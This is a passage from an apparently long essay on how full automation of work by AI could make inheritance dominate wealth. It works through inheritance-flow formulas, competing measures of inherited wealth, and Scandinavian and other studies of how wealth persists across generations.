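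The land under a house might hold its value better than the building. Trammell doubts this will help ordinary owners for long, noting that the price of a median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. City land is expensive because it is close to other people, and he expects that closeness to matter less. This part of his case is weaker, because people who no longer commute might still pay a good deal to live near friends, family and restaurants.

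### Saving before the transition

If catching up later will be nearly impossible, it makes sense to save now. A household that saves 15% of average pay for just ten years in the present-day case ends up with about 20% of average wealth. Relative to the average, that is more than eight times what it would have after saving at the same rate for 40 years in the automated case with ordinary returns. It would carry that position into the automated economy if it owns the same mix of assets as everyone else.

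*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which every household knows that AI may take over all work but not when. Once it does, the income that used to go to workers is divided among households according to their wealth. Every household therefore has a reason to save more beforehand, in addition to the return on its investments.

In Maresca's model, households compete to save for a larger share of future income. This raises one-year interest rates to about 10% or 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival people believe, compared with about 3% if wealth has no effect on who gets the income. Households at first save around 80% of output, which Maresca calls extreme. Because everyone increases their saving equally, nobody gains a larger share, and all of them would be better off if they could agree to save less.

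That last result follows from the assumption that all households start with the same wealth and the same beliefs, so the model cannot show who would come out ahead in reality. But the rule for dividing AI income gives a hint. If AI income is proportional to wealth, a household with a tenth of the average wealth gets a tenth of the average AI income. If it is proportional to the square of wealth, the household gets at most a hundredth. Maresca thinks a rule tilted toward the rich is plausible. Under such a rule, saving early would help most for people who are already wealthy, and the quarter of Americans with no wealth or with net debts would have to compete with them from zero.

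### Waiting for an inheritance

People already inherit late in life. According to BenefitsPRO's *A boon for Boomers* (2019), the average age of American heirs rose by a decade between 1989 and 2016, to 51, and more than a quarter of bequests now go to people aged 61 or older. In Britain, the Institute for Fiscal Studies expects people born in the 1960s to be 58 on average when their last surviving parent dies, and people born in the 1980s to be 64, according to Moneyfarm's *The great wealth cascade too late for too many*. It expects about a third of the younger group to be at least 70.

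Heirs without wages would wait for their inheritance in much the same position as the later generations in Sachs and Kotlikoff's table, and longer lives would lengthen the wait. PYMNTS's *Longevity Rewrites the Economics of Inheritance* estimates that if affluent retirees live to 92 instead of 82, their children will inherit about a decade later.

A gift made early could be surprisingly small and still match decades of saving from wages. The table shows how much a child would need at the start of adulthood, when average household income is $100,000, to match 40 years of saving 15% of average pay. It assumes the child reinvests all the returns.

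| Case | Gift that matches 40 years of saving | As a share of average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | $244,000 | 41% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | $21,000 | 1.1% |
| Automated case with high returns | $7,400 | 2.3% |

In either automated case, parents with average wealth could replace a child's working life of saving by giving the child one or two percent of what they own. Parents with no wealth could not, although the state could give the child the same sum as a capital grant.

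Parents who can afford such gifts may still hold back. Trammell cites research suggesting that around half of what people leave is money they had kept in case they lived longer, and longer lives strengthen the reason to keep it. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, people who expect a longer retirement save more for it, which would give parents more to hand over but also more years to pay for. Parents who can't go back to work if the money runs out would have to be more careful still. Their children could try to borrow against the inheritance, but a lender would be relying on a will that the parents can change.

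## How much of all wealth is inherited

To see how much wealth passes between generations in a whole country, economists measure the inheritance flow, which is the value of one year's bequests and gifts as a percentage of national income. Alvaredo, Garbinti and Piketty (2015), in *On the share of inheritance in aggregate wealth*, calculate it by multiplying four numbers:

inheritance flow = μ × (1 + v) × m × wealth-income ratio

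- m is the death rate, the number of adults who die in a year divided by the number of adults.
- μ (the Greek letter mu) is the average wealth of adults at death divided by the average wealth of all adults. If everyone spent their last dollar on their last day, μ would be zero.
- v is the value of gifts divided by the value of bequests. Without it, a country where parents gave everything away a few months before they died would seem to have no inheritance at all.

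Suppose 1.2% of adults die each year, those who die have 25% more wealth than the average adult, and people give away $20 during life for every $100 they leave at death. Then people pass on 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.2%, or 1.8%, of all private wealth each year. In the present-day case that is 10.8% of national income, or an average of $10,800 per household, although most households receive nothing in most years.

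| Case | Wealth-income ratio | Inheritance flow, % of national income | Inheritance flow compared with all pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | 6 | 10.8% | 15% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | 19 | 34.2% | 6.8 times |
| Automated case with high returns | about 3.2 | 5.7% | 1.1 times |

The flow is smaller in the high-returns case than today, but even so, heirs receive more in a year than all workers earn.

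The 1.8% is probably too low for an economy without wages. Piketty (2010), in *On the Long Run Evolution of Inheritance*, shows that if all saving comes out of capital income, the annual flow of inheritance as a share of income equals the wealth-income ratio divided by the length of a generation. Suppose adults live from 20 to 80, have their children at 30 and can't save from pay. They own nothing until their parents die, when they are 50, so people between 50 and 80 hold all the wealth. One adult in sixty dies each year and leaves twice the average wealth, so a thirtieth of all wealth, or 3.3%, changes hands. If people lived to 110, they would inherit later, but the rate would still be a thirtieth, because only one adult in ninety would die each year and each would leave three times the average.

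If 3.3% of wealth is passed on each year, the flow is 63% of national income in the automated case with ordinary returns and 10.6% in the one with high returns. France before the First World War came close to this pattern. Its wealth belonged largely to people who lived off what they owned, and Alvaredo and colleagues estimate that more than 3.5% of it changed hands each year around 1910. The rate fell to 2% by 1950 and had risen to about 2.5% by 2010.

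### Four ways to count inherited wealth

The inheritance flow covers a single year, while the inherited share of wealth covers everything people own now. To calculate that share, economists have to decide how to treat the returns heirs have earned since they inherited and the money they have spent.

In a simple example, Ana and Ben each inherited $100,000 thirty years ago, and Carla inherited nothing. Investments have returned 5% a year after inflation, compounded continuously, so $100,000 left untouched would have grown to about $448,000. Ana spent some of hers and has $300,000. Ben added savings and has $600,000. Carla saved $300,000 from her pay. Together they own $1.2 million.

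The economist Franco Modigliani counted only the original sums, adjusted for inflation, which makes $200,000 of the $1.2 million inherited, or 17%. Laurence Kotlikoff and Lawrence Summers also counted the returns on those sums, which raises the inherited amount to $896,000, or 75%.

Both measures have a flaw. Modigliani treats the returns on an inheritance as if the heir had earned them, so the economist Alan Blinder objected that a Rockefeller who never worked and spent only part of the family income would count as having saved for retirement. Kotlikoff and Summers count inherited money even after the heir has spent it. If Ana had spent everything, the three would together own $900,000, and Kotlikoff and Summers would put the inherited part at $896,000, even though Ben and Carla saved half of the $900,000 themselves.

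Piketty, Gilles Postel-Vinay and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal avoid both problems by calculating inherited wealth separately for each person, as the smaller of their current wealth and their inheritance plus returns. This method counts all of Ana's $300,000, $448,000 of Ben's wealth and none of Carla's as inherited, or 62% of the total. If Ana had spent everything, the share would be 50%. This is the best of the measures, but it needs records linking people's current wealth to what they inherited decades ago, which few countries have.

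For countries without such records, Alvaredo and colleagues propose a simplified formula:

inherited share = inheritance flow / (inheritance flow + labor share × saving rate)

This calculation treats all wealth as starting either as an inheritance or as savings from pay. It leaves out returns because they should raise both kinds in the same proportion. In the present-day case, the country must save 12% of its income to keep its wealth-income ratio at 6. If people save the same fraction of their pay as of their other income, saving from pay is 70% of that 12%, or 8.4% of national income. The inheritance flow is 10.8% of national income, so the inherited share is 10.8 / (10.8 + 8.4), or 56%.

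### The measures in the three cases

If the flow is a constant fraction of income, the first two measures also reduce to formulas. H is the length of a generation, 30 years, and 1.8% is the fraction of wealth that is passed on each year. The formulas omit inheritances received more than 30 years ago, on the assumption that most of the recipients have died.

- Modigliani: 1.8% × (1 − e^(−gH)) / g
- Kotlikoff and Summers: 1.8% × (e^((r−g)H) − 1) / (r − g)

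| Case | Modigliani | Kotlikoff and Summers | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | 41% | 88% | 56% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| Automated case with high returns | 9% | 344% | 64% |

No row can include the person-by-person measure, because averages for a country don't reveal who spent an inheritance and who added to it.

The two older measures fail badly in the high-returns case. With growth of 20% a year, national income multiplies about 400 times in 30 years, so an inheritance from 30 years ago is negligible next to today's wealth unless its returns count. Modigliani leaves the returns out and puts the inherited share at 9%. With a return of 30% a year, an inheritance would have grown 20 times as much as the economy if the heir had spent none of it. Kotlikoff and Summers assume that all heirs do this, although owners in this case spend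 a third of their returns, so their estimate of inherited wealth is more than three times total wealth.

The simplified formula does better, but its estimate of 64% is too low because it assumes that workers save the same fraction of their income as owners, which here is 63%. If workers instead saved 15% of their pay, the inherited share would be 88%, or 98% with ordinary returns. If a thirtieth of wealth also changed hands each year, these shares would be 93% and 99%.

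Economists usually expect fast growth to make inheritance less important, because what parents saved from their low incomes is small compared with what their children earn. Piketty partly explains the small inheritances of the postwar decades this way. This effect depends on children being able to save from their pay. When nearly all income goes to owners, growth comes from owners reinvesting, and the new wealth belongs to people who already had some.

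### The dispute over American wealth

In the 1980s, Modigliani concluded that 20% to 30% of wealth in the United States was inherited, while Kotlikoff and Summers put the share at 80% or more. Both sides relied on a single estimate of the American inheritance flow, for 1962, and assumed that it held for other years.

Alvaredo and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how returns on inherited wealth are treated. In their example, annual inheritances equal 10% of income, wealth is four times income, growth is 2% and the return on wealth is 4%. The inherited share of wealth is then 56% if returns on inheritances are excluded and 103% if they are included.

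Davies, Lluberas and Waldenström (2024), in *Long-Term Trends in the Distribution of Wealth and Inheritance*, give returns a smaller role. Adding only returns to Modigliani's calculation raises the share from about 20% to between 35% and 40%. The rest of the gap to 80% comes from other choices, such as whether to count parents' spending on their children's education as an inheritance. These accounts are compatible, because the effect of adding returns depends on how far *r* exceeds *g*. Adding returns doubles the share in the present-day case and multiplies it by 38 in the high-returns case.

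### Two centuries of estimates

France has the best records because its inheritance tax, which dates from 1791, applied in principle to every bequest. *Wealth and Inheritance in the Long Run* (Piketty and Zucman, 2015) estimates that the amount inherited each year in France was 20% to 25% of national income from 1820 to 1910, less than 5% in the middle of the twentieth century and about 15% in the early twenty-first.

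The fall happened because wars, inflation and taxes cut France's wealth from six or seven years of income to two or three, and left the old relatively poor. People who had lost their savings in middle age had no time to rebuild them before they died. Later generations had time to build up savings, asset prices recovered, and growth slowed from 5.2% a year between 1949 and 1979 to 1.7% over the next three decades.

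Alvaredo and colleagues estimate that the inherited share of wealth follows the same path with a delay, because it depends on decades of earlier flows. The average share for France, Germany and Britain was over 70% around 1900 to 1910, under 40% around 1970 to 1980, and 50% to 60% in the first decade of this century. In France alone, it was about two-thirds in 2010 by the person-by-person measure.

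The inherited share of American wealth was below 60% before the First World War, probably because immigrants seldom arrived with an inheritance. It then fell less than Europe's, and was around 50% in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Garbinti (2018), in *The share of inheritance in aggregate wealth*. The trend since then is much less certain. Only about one death in a thousand led to federal estate tax in 2012, so the tax records contain little information about ordinary bequests or gifts. Alvaredo and colleagues therefore made two estimates. If Americans still give $20 during life for every $100 they leave at death, the inherited share has risen moderately and is close to the French and British shares. If gifts have grown to $80 for every $100, as they have in France and Germany, the inherited share is higher in the United States than in any of the European countries.

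American households report far less inheritance than either estimate implies. In the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, the gifts and bequests people reported receiving came to between 19% and 58% of the estimated flow, depending on the year, and 24% in 2013. Calculations from such surveys therefore produce low inherited shares. Davies and colleagues cite 23% for the United States and, for Britain in 2004, 16% without returns and 28% with them. The survey figures are probably too low, because people forget some of what they received and the richest seldom answer surveys. But part of the gap could also come from an estimated flow that is too high.

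Davies and colleagues also doubt that inheritance has returned as strongly as the ratio of inheritance flows to national income suggests. That ratio rises when wealth grows faster than income, even if people pass on the same fraction of their wealth as before. As a share of wealth, the flow has risen less in France since 1980 and has fallen in Sweden and Britain. The British flow was 22% of national income in 1900, 5% in 1980 and only 7% in 2008, though families may not have reported all their gifts to the tax authorities.

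This objection matters for the history but does little to weaken the forecast for an automated economy. An heir cares about the size of an inheritance compared with what people earn, and that rises whether families pass on a larger fraction of their wealth or have more wealth to pass on.

Piketty also projected the French inheritance flow. With growth of 1.7% and a return of 3% after tax, he expected it to settle at about 16% of national income by 2040. With growth of 1% and a return of 5%, he expected it to reach 22% to 23% after 2050, as in the nineteenth century. Neither projection includes automation on the scale of the automated cases.

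### Geerolf's objection

Much of the case for a return of inheritance rests on the French figures, and the economist François Geerolf thinks they may be twice too high. He makes his argument in two short, unfinished drafts. In the first, *Comment on Piketty (2011)*, he criticizes the estimates of the flow:

- The rise in gifts after 2000 depends on a single year, 2006. Tax rules had just become more generous, and families who had already used their tax-free allowance seven to ten years earlier could use it again.
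- Piketty adds too much for property that escapes the tax records. He treats 20% of real estate as exempt, for instance, though Geerolf says that this exemption applies only to surviving spouses.
- Some wealth counts twice, first when it passes to a widow or widower and again when it passes to the children.

Geerolf also disputes that Piketty's two estimates independently confirm each other. One comes from tax records, and the other from total wealth, death rates and the wealth of each age group. But the second takes its figure for gifts, the v in the formula, from the same tax records. Geerolf is right about this, because an error in the gift figure would make both estimates wrong.

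Overstated gifts alone can't make the estimated flow twice the true one. Piketty's estimate for France puts gifts at about 80% of bequests. If the true figure were 20%, the flow would be a third lower, or about 10% of national income instead of 15%. If it were 50%, roughly the level in Germany, the flow would be 12.5%. The exemptions and the double counting would have to account for the rest of a twofold error, and Geerolf doesn't add them up in his draft. Piketty responds on gifts in a footnote that Geerolf quotes. He says they began to rise before the new tax breaks of the late 1990s and 2000s, and that families probably report them less fully than bequests.

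In the second draft, *Comment on Alvaredo, Garbinti, Piketty (2017)*, Geerolf says he thinks the inherited share is probably well below 50%, but he offers no calculation. He calls it arbitrary to add up inheritance flows over 30 years. The length of the period doesn't affect the simplified formula's result when flows are steady, but it does when they have been rising. In France, where they have risen, a longer period would include more of the postwar years, when flows were low, and so give a lower share.

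He also questions comparing bequests with net saving, which is what savers put aside minus what other people withdraw. He doesn't develop the objection, but it is serious. In a country without growth, workers might save for retirement, retirees spend their savings, and a few people die early and leave bequests. Net saving would be zero, so the simplified formula would put the inherited share at 100%, even though people saved nearly all the wealth themselves.

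Alvaredo and colleagues acknowledge an error in the other direction. People who live on their pay save a smaller fraction of their income than people with large inheritances, so the formula overstates workers' saving. In France, they find that the simplified formula always gives a lower figure than the person-by-person measure, which suggests that the second error is the larger one there. The comparison isn't decisive, because they extrapolated part of the French series from records for Paris.

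If the flow were half as large in all three cases, the inherited share in the present-day case would drop from 56% to 39%. In the automated cases, with workers saving 15% of their pay, it would drop only from 98% to 96% with ordinary returns and from 88% to 79% with high returns. Geerolf's objection could therefore change the estimate of how much of today's wealth is inherited without weakening the argument about automation much.

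### Newer estimates

Swiss data provide a check that doesn't depend on French gifts. E4S's *Wealth and Inheritance in 21st-Century Switzerland* uses published totals and 16.7 million tax records from the cantons of Bern and Lucerne. The Swiss flow rose from 32 billion francs in 2000, or 6.7% of gross domestic product, to 100 billion francs in 2025, or 11.6%. Private wealth grew from 2.9 to 4.2 times gross domestic product over the same years, so the fraction of wealth that changes hands each year rose from about 2.3% to about 2.8%. Roughly two-thirds of the increase in the flow relative to gross domestic product came from the growth of wealth, as Davies and colleagues would expect, and the rest came from people passing on a larger fraction of it.

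Swiss parents give about 50 francs during life for every 100 they leave at death, and that ratio has stayed roughly constant. They also spend little of their wealth in old age. Average wealth falls only about 15% between retirement and death, and if gifts are not subtracted, it keeps rising until death. This behavior keeps μ high. The median age of heirs has risen from 56 at the start of the century to 60, while the median age of gift recipients has stayed at about 42.

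Italy's inheritance flow is larger. It has doubled since the mid-1990s to about 250 billion euros a year, or 15% of national income, according to a passage quoted in a CUNY Graduate Center (2025) interview with the economist Salvatore Morelli. This share matches the disputed French estimate but supports it only weakly, because the Italian researchers also had to add allowances for unreported and exempt property.

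Demetrio Guzzardi and Morelli (2025) attempt the first estimates for the whole world in *The Return of Inheritance*, a set of preliminary conference slides. They apply the formula for the flow to each country. For μ they use household surveys from 25 countries and give every other country the average of those 25. For gifts they assume either a constant 20% of bequests or a rise from 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2020. They find that inheritance has become more important since 1995 in most regions, though not in Africa or the Middle East, and expect people to pass on more than $70 trillion over the next ten years.

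Guzzardi and Morelli attribute almost a third of the world's wealth to inheritance and call this a lower bound. They add up 25 years of inheritance flows without including returns or adjusting for inflation, so their measure is stricter than Modigliani's. But they also count inheritances that people have since spent, which raises the figure, so the true share could be lower. The estimate's main weakness is that for most countries nobody has measured how much wealth people have when they die.

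Inheritance is easier to track among billionaires. In 2025, 91 heirs inherited a record $297.8 billion, according to the Swiss bank UBS's yearly survey of the very rich (Ma 2025, *The $124 trillion Great Wealth Transfer is intensifying*). That was about 1.9% of all billionaire wealth, close to the 1.8% in the three cases. In the same year, 196 people became billionaires through business, with $386.5 billion between them. In this year's survey, UBS (2026) counts 1,001 billionaires with inherited fortunes, up from 860, and 2,301 self-made ones, up from 2,059. The number of heirs grew by a larger percentage, but self-made billionaires still hold more than two-thirds of billionaire wealth.

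These counts classify each fortune as either inherited or self-made, so someone who turned a family loan into a billion dollars can appear as entirely self-made. They may also miss heirs. Research on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans has found that fewer of them inherited their wealth than in the 1980s, but Alvaredo and colleagues point out that heirs' fortunes are harder to spot, because heirs often avoid publicity and spread their money over many investments, while founders tend to enjoy publicity.

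## How strongly children's wealth follows their parents' wealth

The argument about automation depends on rich families staying rich, and that depends on who inherits as well as how much. If every family inherited the same sum, inheritance could account for half of all wealth without giving anyone an advantage. Economists study how persistent wealth is across generations by comparing children's wealth rank with their parents'. The more closely the ranks match, the stronger the persistence.

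The usual measure is the rank correlation. Suppose it is 0.4. Parents at the 90th percentile are 40 places above the middle, so their children will on average be 0.4 × 40, or 16, places above it, at the 66th percentile. Parents at the 20th percentile are 30 places below the middle, and their children will on average be at the 38th. Individual children's ranks vary widely around these averages. With a correlation of zero, knowing the parents' rank would not help predict the child's, and with a correlation of 1 every child would have the same rank as their parents.

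Rank correlations don't measure the size of the wealth gaps between people. If the richest tenth became twice as rich and nobody's rank changed, the rank correlation would stay the same, but having rich parents would be worth much more. Persistence in rank could therefore stay at today's level in an automated economy and still matter more than it does now.

### Four generations in Malmö

In 1938, researchers surveyed the third-grade pupils of Malmö, Sweden, most of them born in 1928. Adermon, Lindahl and Waldenström, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility and the Role of Inheritance*, traced the pupils' parents, children and grandchildren through official registers. They collected the older wealth and inheritance records by hand from tax archives. Their main analysis covers 1,147 of the pupils, 2,100 of their children and 3,755 of their grandchildren.

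| Generation | Age when wealth was recorded | Correlation with parents | With grandparents | With great-grandparents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 57–63 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Their children | 42–49 | 0.39 | 0.17 | – |
| Their grandchildren | about 20 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The estimate in the first row is the least certain because the tax registers list no wealth for most of the pupils' parents, so many families share the lowest rank. When Adermon and colleagues used the parents' estates at death instead, the correlation was 0.33. The rise from 0.30 to 0.39 is statistically significant, but the records also changed between generations.

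If wealth passed only from parent to child, the correlation between grandparents' and grandchildren's wealth would be about 0.12 (0.30 × 0.39). It is actually 0.17, so family advantages fade more slowly than a study of two generations would suggest. Most of the grandparents' influence still comes through the parents. Among people whose parents were equally wealthy, the grandparents' wealth made little difference, though the sample is too small to rule out a sizable effect.

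Wealth persists more strongly between generations at the top. Children whose parents were in the richest tenth had about a 41% chance of being in the richest tenth themselves, compared with 7% for other children, a difference of 34 percentage points. Adermon and colleagues describe the 34% as the probability itself, but a regression of this kind gives the difference between the two groups.

The youngest generation gives a hint of how closely children's wealth might follow their parents' without wages. The correlation with parents' wealth was 0.52 among those aged 18 or under, compared with 0.27 among those over 18. Children own little except what relatives have given them, so their wealth ranking follows their family's. The ranking changes as they grow up, take jobs and borrow. In Denmark, economists found that the correlation rises again later in life. In an economy without wages, the correlation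 for adults might stay closer to the children's figure, although a ranking based on a few savings accounts is a poor guide to a ranking based on fortunes.

### Inheritance, education and pay

To find out why wealth persists across generations, Adermon and colleagues studied 386 of the former pupils who had received bequests from both parents. The correlation between their wealth and their parents' wealth was 0.31. Among those who had inherited similar amounts, it was about 0.15.

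Adermon and colleagues then subtracted inheritances from each person's wealth and compared the remainder with the parents' wealth. When they assumed that inheritances had earned 3% a year, they found no statistically significant link. Assuming instead that the inheritances had shrunk by 3% a year as heirs spent them, they found a correlation of 0.15 to 0.19. They conclude that bequests and gifts account for at least half of the link between parents' and children's wealth.

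Education and earnings account for about a quarter of the correlation between parents' and children's wealth. When Adermon and colleagues compared people with similar schooling and lifetime pay, whose parents also had similar schooling and pay, the correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.21.

The estimate for inheritance may be too high. People who expect a large bequest may save less, so subtracting the bequest makes them look poorer than they would have been without rich parents. Another comparison in the same study conflicts with the main result. The correlation was 0.23 among pupils whose parents had both died and 0.30 among those with a living parent, but it should be higher in the first group if bequests strengthen the link. Adermon and colleagues trust this comparison less than their records of actual bequests, because people whose parents die early differ in other ways from people whose parents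 live long. Still, 386 people from one city is a small sample for estimating inheritance's share precisely.

### Children who don't share their parents' genes

Rich parents might have rich children because they pass on genes for skills or patience that would have made the children rich anyway. Studying adopted children helps separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing and money.

Between 1965 and 1986, Norwegian families adopted many children born in South Korea. The adoption agency matched infants with approved families in the order applications arrived. Parents could not ask for a boy, a girl or a particular background, so the match was close to random. Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning (2021), in *Why Do Wealthy Parents Have Wealthy Children?*, compared 2,254 of these adoptees with 1.2 million Norwegians raised by their biological parents.

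The rank correlation between parents' and children's wealth was 0.16 for adoptees and 0.24 for non-adoptees. An extra $10,000 of parental wealth was associated with an extra $2,250 of wealth for an adoptee and $5,750 for a biological child. Among families with both adopted and biological children, the figures were $2,760 and $4,680. Genes seem to matter, but growing up in a wealthy home also makes children wealthier, even when they are not genetically related to their parents.

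An extra $10,000 of parental wealth added about a hundredth of a year to adoptees' schooling and had no detectable effect on their income, so better jobs do not explain their advantage in wealth. Gifts and other transfers from parents explained about a third of the effect of parents' wealth on adoptees' wealth. Fagereng and colleagues could not explain most of the rest, though they found that adoptees tended to copy their adoptive parents' willingness to hold shares. If parents pass on an advantage mostly through money and investing habits, it should survive the loss of wages to automation.

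The random match doesn't prove that the parents' money itself made the difference, because wealthy parents may raise children differently in ways the registers don't record. The children were also only 36 on average, and most had not yet inherited.

Sweden's registers identify adoptees' biological parents as well as their adoptive ones. Black, Devereux and colleagues (2019), in *Poor Little Rich Kids?*, used these records to study 2,598 adoptees born between 1950 and 1970. Adoptees ranked 2.7 places higher in wealth, on average, for every ten places higher their adoptive parents ranked. The figure for their biological parents was 1.1 places. Among children raised by their biological parents it was 3.5 places, close to the sum of the two.

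These figures cover people who still had a living adoptive parent. When Black and colleagues added just over 100 families in which both adoptive parents had died, the estimated link with the adoptive parents' wealth was 0.51 in those families and 0.23 in the rest. This difference is consistent with a large role for bequests, but the higher estimate comes from very few families.

Caseworkers chose the adoptive families in Sweden, so the match was not strictly random. But adoptive parents' wealth was only weakly related to biological parents' wealth, so the caseworkers' choices are unlikely to have distorted the result much. The link with biological parents' wealth may reflect conditions in the womb as well as genes.

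Black and colleagues found that adopted children's education followed their biological parents more closely than their adoptive parents, while their saving and investing followed their adoptive parents more closely. So the genetic part of wealth persistence probably depends more on work than the other parts do.

### Six centuries, and a lost fortune

Malmö's records cover about a century, and to look further back, economists often have to compare people with the same surname. In *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2021), Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence's tax records of 1427 with those of its taxpayers in 2011. People whose namesakes were well off in the fifteenth century still tended to have higher incomes and more wealth. This is good evidence that some advantage lasts for centuries, but it doesn't reliably show how much one generation passes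 to the next, because surnames link groups of people rather than a particular parent and child. The comparison also omits families that died out or left the city.

Researchers can use a sudden loss of wealth to test whether families keep their high position because of their money. When slavery ended in the United States, slaveholders lost much of what the law had counted as their property. In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson compared these families with others that had been equally rich before the Civil War but had held less of their wealth in enslaved people. By 1900, the slaveholders' sons had almost caught up with the sons of the other families. Ager and colleagues think marriages and social connections helped them.

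The census stopped recording people's wealth after 1870, so much of the evidence about the sons concerns their occupations. Even so, the recovery suggests that a rich family can lose a fortune and regain its position through work and contacts. An automated economy would offer fewer opportunities to do this through work.

### What happens to persistence when wages disappear

Wages affect the persistence of wealth across generations in two opposite ways. They help rich parents pass on an advantage through schooling and good jobs, but they also let children of poor parents get ahead and children of rich parents fall behind. Removing wages removes both effects, so persistence could rise a lot or hardly at all.

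Suppose that the correlation is 0.4 and that a quarter of the link runs through education and pay, as in Malmö. Parents' wealth then accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the differences in children's wealth, and everything else accounts for 84%. Without wages, the link weakens from 0.4 to 0.3, but the differences that came from people's careers also vanish. The new correlation is:

0.3 / √(0.3² + remaining differences)

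If careers caused half of the 84%, the remaining differences would be 0.42 and the correlation would be 0.42, almost the same as before. If careers caused nine-tenths, the remaining differences would be 0.084 and the correlation would be 0.72. The rest of the 84% comes from things like spending habits, investment luck, marriage and the number of siblings who share an estate, which would still change families' relative wealth in an automated economy. None of the studies above measures how much of the 84% careers caused.

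### Whether inheritances widen the gap

Most studies find that inheritance at first makes wealth less unequal, at least in relative terms, even though rich parents leave more than poor ones.

Elinder, Erixson and Waldenström (2018), in *Inheritance and wealth inequality*, used records of the 168,000 people who died in Sweden between 2002 and 2004 and their 475,000 heirs. Adding the inheritances to what the heirs already owned lowered the Gini coefficient of their wealth by about 7%. Rich heirs received more money, but poor heirs received more relative to what they already owned. Heirs do not inherit debts, which makes inheritances more equal than wealth.

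Suppose Dana owns $50,000 and inherits $50,000, while Erik owns $1 million and inherits $300,000. Erik has 20 times as much as Dana before the inheritances and 13 times as much afterward, so relative inequality falls. But the gap between them grows from $950,000 to $1.2 million. Elinder and colleagues found both effects in the Swedish records.

The equalizing effect shrinks when heirs start to spend. Elinder and colleagues compared people who had just inherited with people who would inherit a year or two later, and found that the Gini coefficient fell by about 4% instead of 7%.

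Nekoei and Seim (2021) found in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?* that this effect reverses over a longer period. They compared Swedes of the same age who lost a parent at different times. The average heir used up the inheritance within a decade, while wealthy heirs kept almost all of theirs. If Dana has used up her $50,000 after ten years and Erik still has his $300,000, he has 26 times as much wealth as she does, leaving aside any other changes in their wealth.

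Nekoei and Seim found that rich heirs kept their capital because it earned more, not because they were thriftier. Rich heirs drew on their inheritances about as heavily as other heirs did. Heirs used the money mostly for spending and partly to make up for working less.

In one of their calculations, heirs with an extra 58,000 kronor of wealth used about 7,600 kronor, or 13% of the original sum, in the fifth year. An heir who takes out that share every year and earns a steady 5% return will run out of money in about ten years. Keeping the capital whole would take a 13% return, which is a lot to expect year after year, so it is uncertain how long wealthy heirs can go on this way.

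The same rate of spending has very different results in the two automated cases. With ordinary returns of 5%, the inheritance would last ten years, and an heir without wages would then have nothing to live on. With returns of 30%, the inheritance would grow by 17% in the first year even after the heir took out 13%. That is slower than the economy's growth of 20%. But the withdrawals stay the same size while the capital grows, so the inheritance would grow faster than the economy from the third year. Heirs without wages might not spend as freely as the Swedes, who could run down an inheritance because most of them also had pay or a pension.

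Morelli, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of inheritances on wealth inequality in rich countries*, help to reconcile these findings by separating inheritances by size. Using surveys from Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Great Britain and the United States, they estimate that wealth inequality would fall if slightly more people received an ordinary inheritance, but rise if slightly more received a large one, generally meaning one in the top 5% of transfers. Surveys tend to miss the very rich, so these estimates are least reliable for the largest transfers.

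An ordinary inheritance reduces inequality because it goes to someone with little wealth, but people whose parents have nothing to leave don't benefit. If fewer families could buy a house or build up a pension from wages, there would be fewer modest estates to pass on, and the equalizing effect would weaken over the following generations.

### Norway, with wages and without them

Inheritance can be a large share of people's wealth even when it is a small share of the money they receive over their lives. For example, someone who earns $1.9 million over a career and inherits $100,000 gets 5% of their lifetime money from inheritance. If they spend nearly all their pay and end up with $200,000, the inheritance equals half of their wealth.

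Black, Devereux and colleagues (2022), in *The (Un)Importance of Inheritance*, take the first view. They used tax records for Norway's whole population from 1995 to 2013 to calculate each person's total inflows, meaning after-tax pay, government transfers, gifts and inheritances, and the returns on all of these. Gifts and inheritances made up about 2% to 5% of inflows, depending on age, and less than 10% even for the wealthiest 1%. Removing every gift and inheritance would have lowered the Gini coefficient of total inflows only from 0.227 to 0.226.

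The exception is people whose parents were in the richest 0.1%. Gifts and inheritances made up about 40% of their inflows. Folkestad (2025), in *The limited role of inheritance in wealth inequality*, puts this group at about 5,500 people. They also tended to receive gifts in their twenties or thirties, while most Norwegians who inherit do so in their fifties.

Families may have hidden some gifts from the tax authorities. When Black and colleagues scaled up the records to match national totals, the share at age 60 rose only from about 5% to 6%. Norway also has generous pensions and free universities, which cover some of what parents pay for elsewhere. The finding that inheritance is a small part of most people's resources is solid for Norway in those years, but it depends on how much people earned.

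The effect of lower pay is easy to calculate. Let x be the share of a person's resources that comes from gifts and inheritances, and suppose all other income falls to a fraction k of its present level. The new share is:

x / (x + (1 − x) × k)

If other income falls to a tenth of its former level (k = 0.1), a share of 5% becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 34%. A share of 2% becomes 17%, and the 40% share for children of the richest parents becomes 87%.

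This calculation leaves the size of every gift and inheritance unchanged, and it cuts government transfers along with pay. The table shows the effect of relaxing each assumption in turn. One row assumes that transfers make up a fifth of other income and don't fall. For the two automated cases, k is the fall in labor's share from 70% to 5% divided by the change in the inheritance flow as a percentage of national income. Here the present-day case stands in for Norway.

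| Scenario | k | Share that is now 2% | Share that is now 5% | Share that is now 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1995–2013 | 1 | 2% | 5% | 40% |
| Pay falls to a tenth, transfers don't fall | 0.28 | 7% | 16% | 70% |
| Automated case with high returns | 0.14 | 13% | 28% | 83% |
| All other income falls to a tenth | 0.1 | 17% | 34% | 87% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | 0.023 | 48% | 70% | 97% |

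Continued government transfers would therefore considerably limit the importance of inheritance, even if pay collapsed. The calculation also assumes that parents would give and leave their children as much as before, and that children would not change how much they work or save. It omits income from wealth people already owned in 1995, which would be a much larger part of income in an automated economy. Including it would raise the share for already-rich families, to the extent that they had inherited that wealth.

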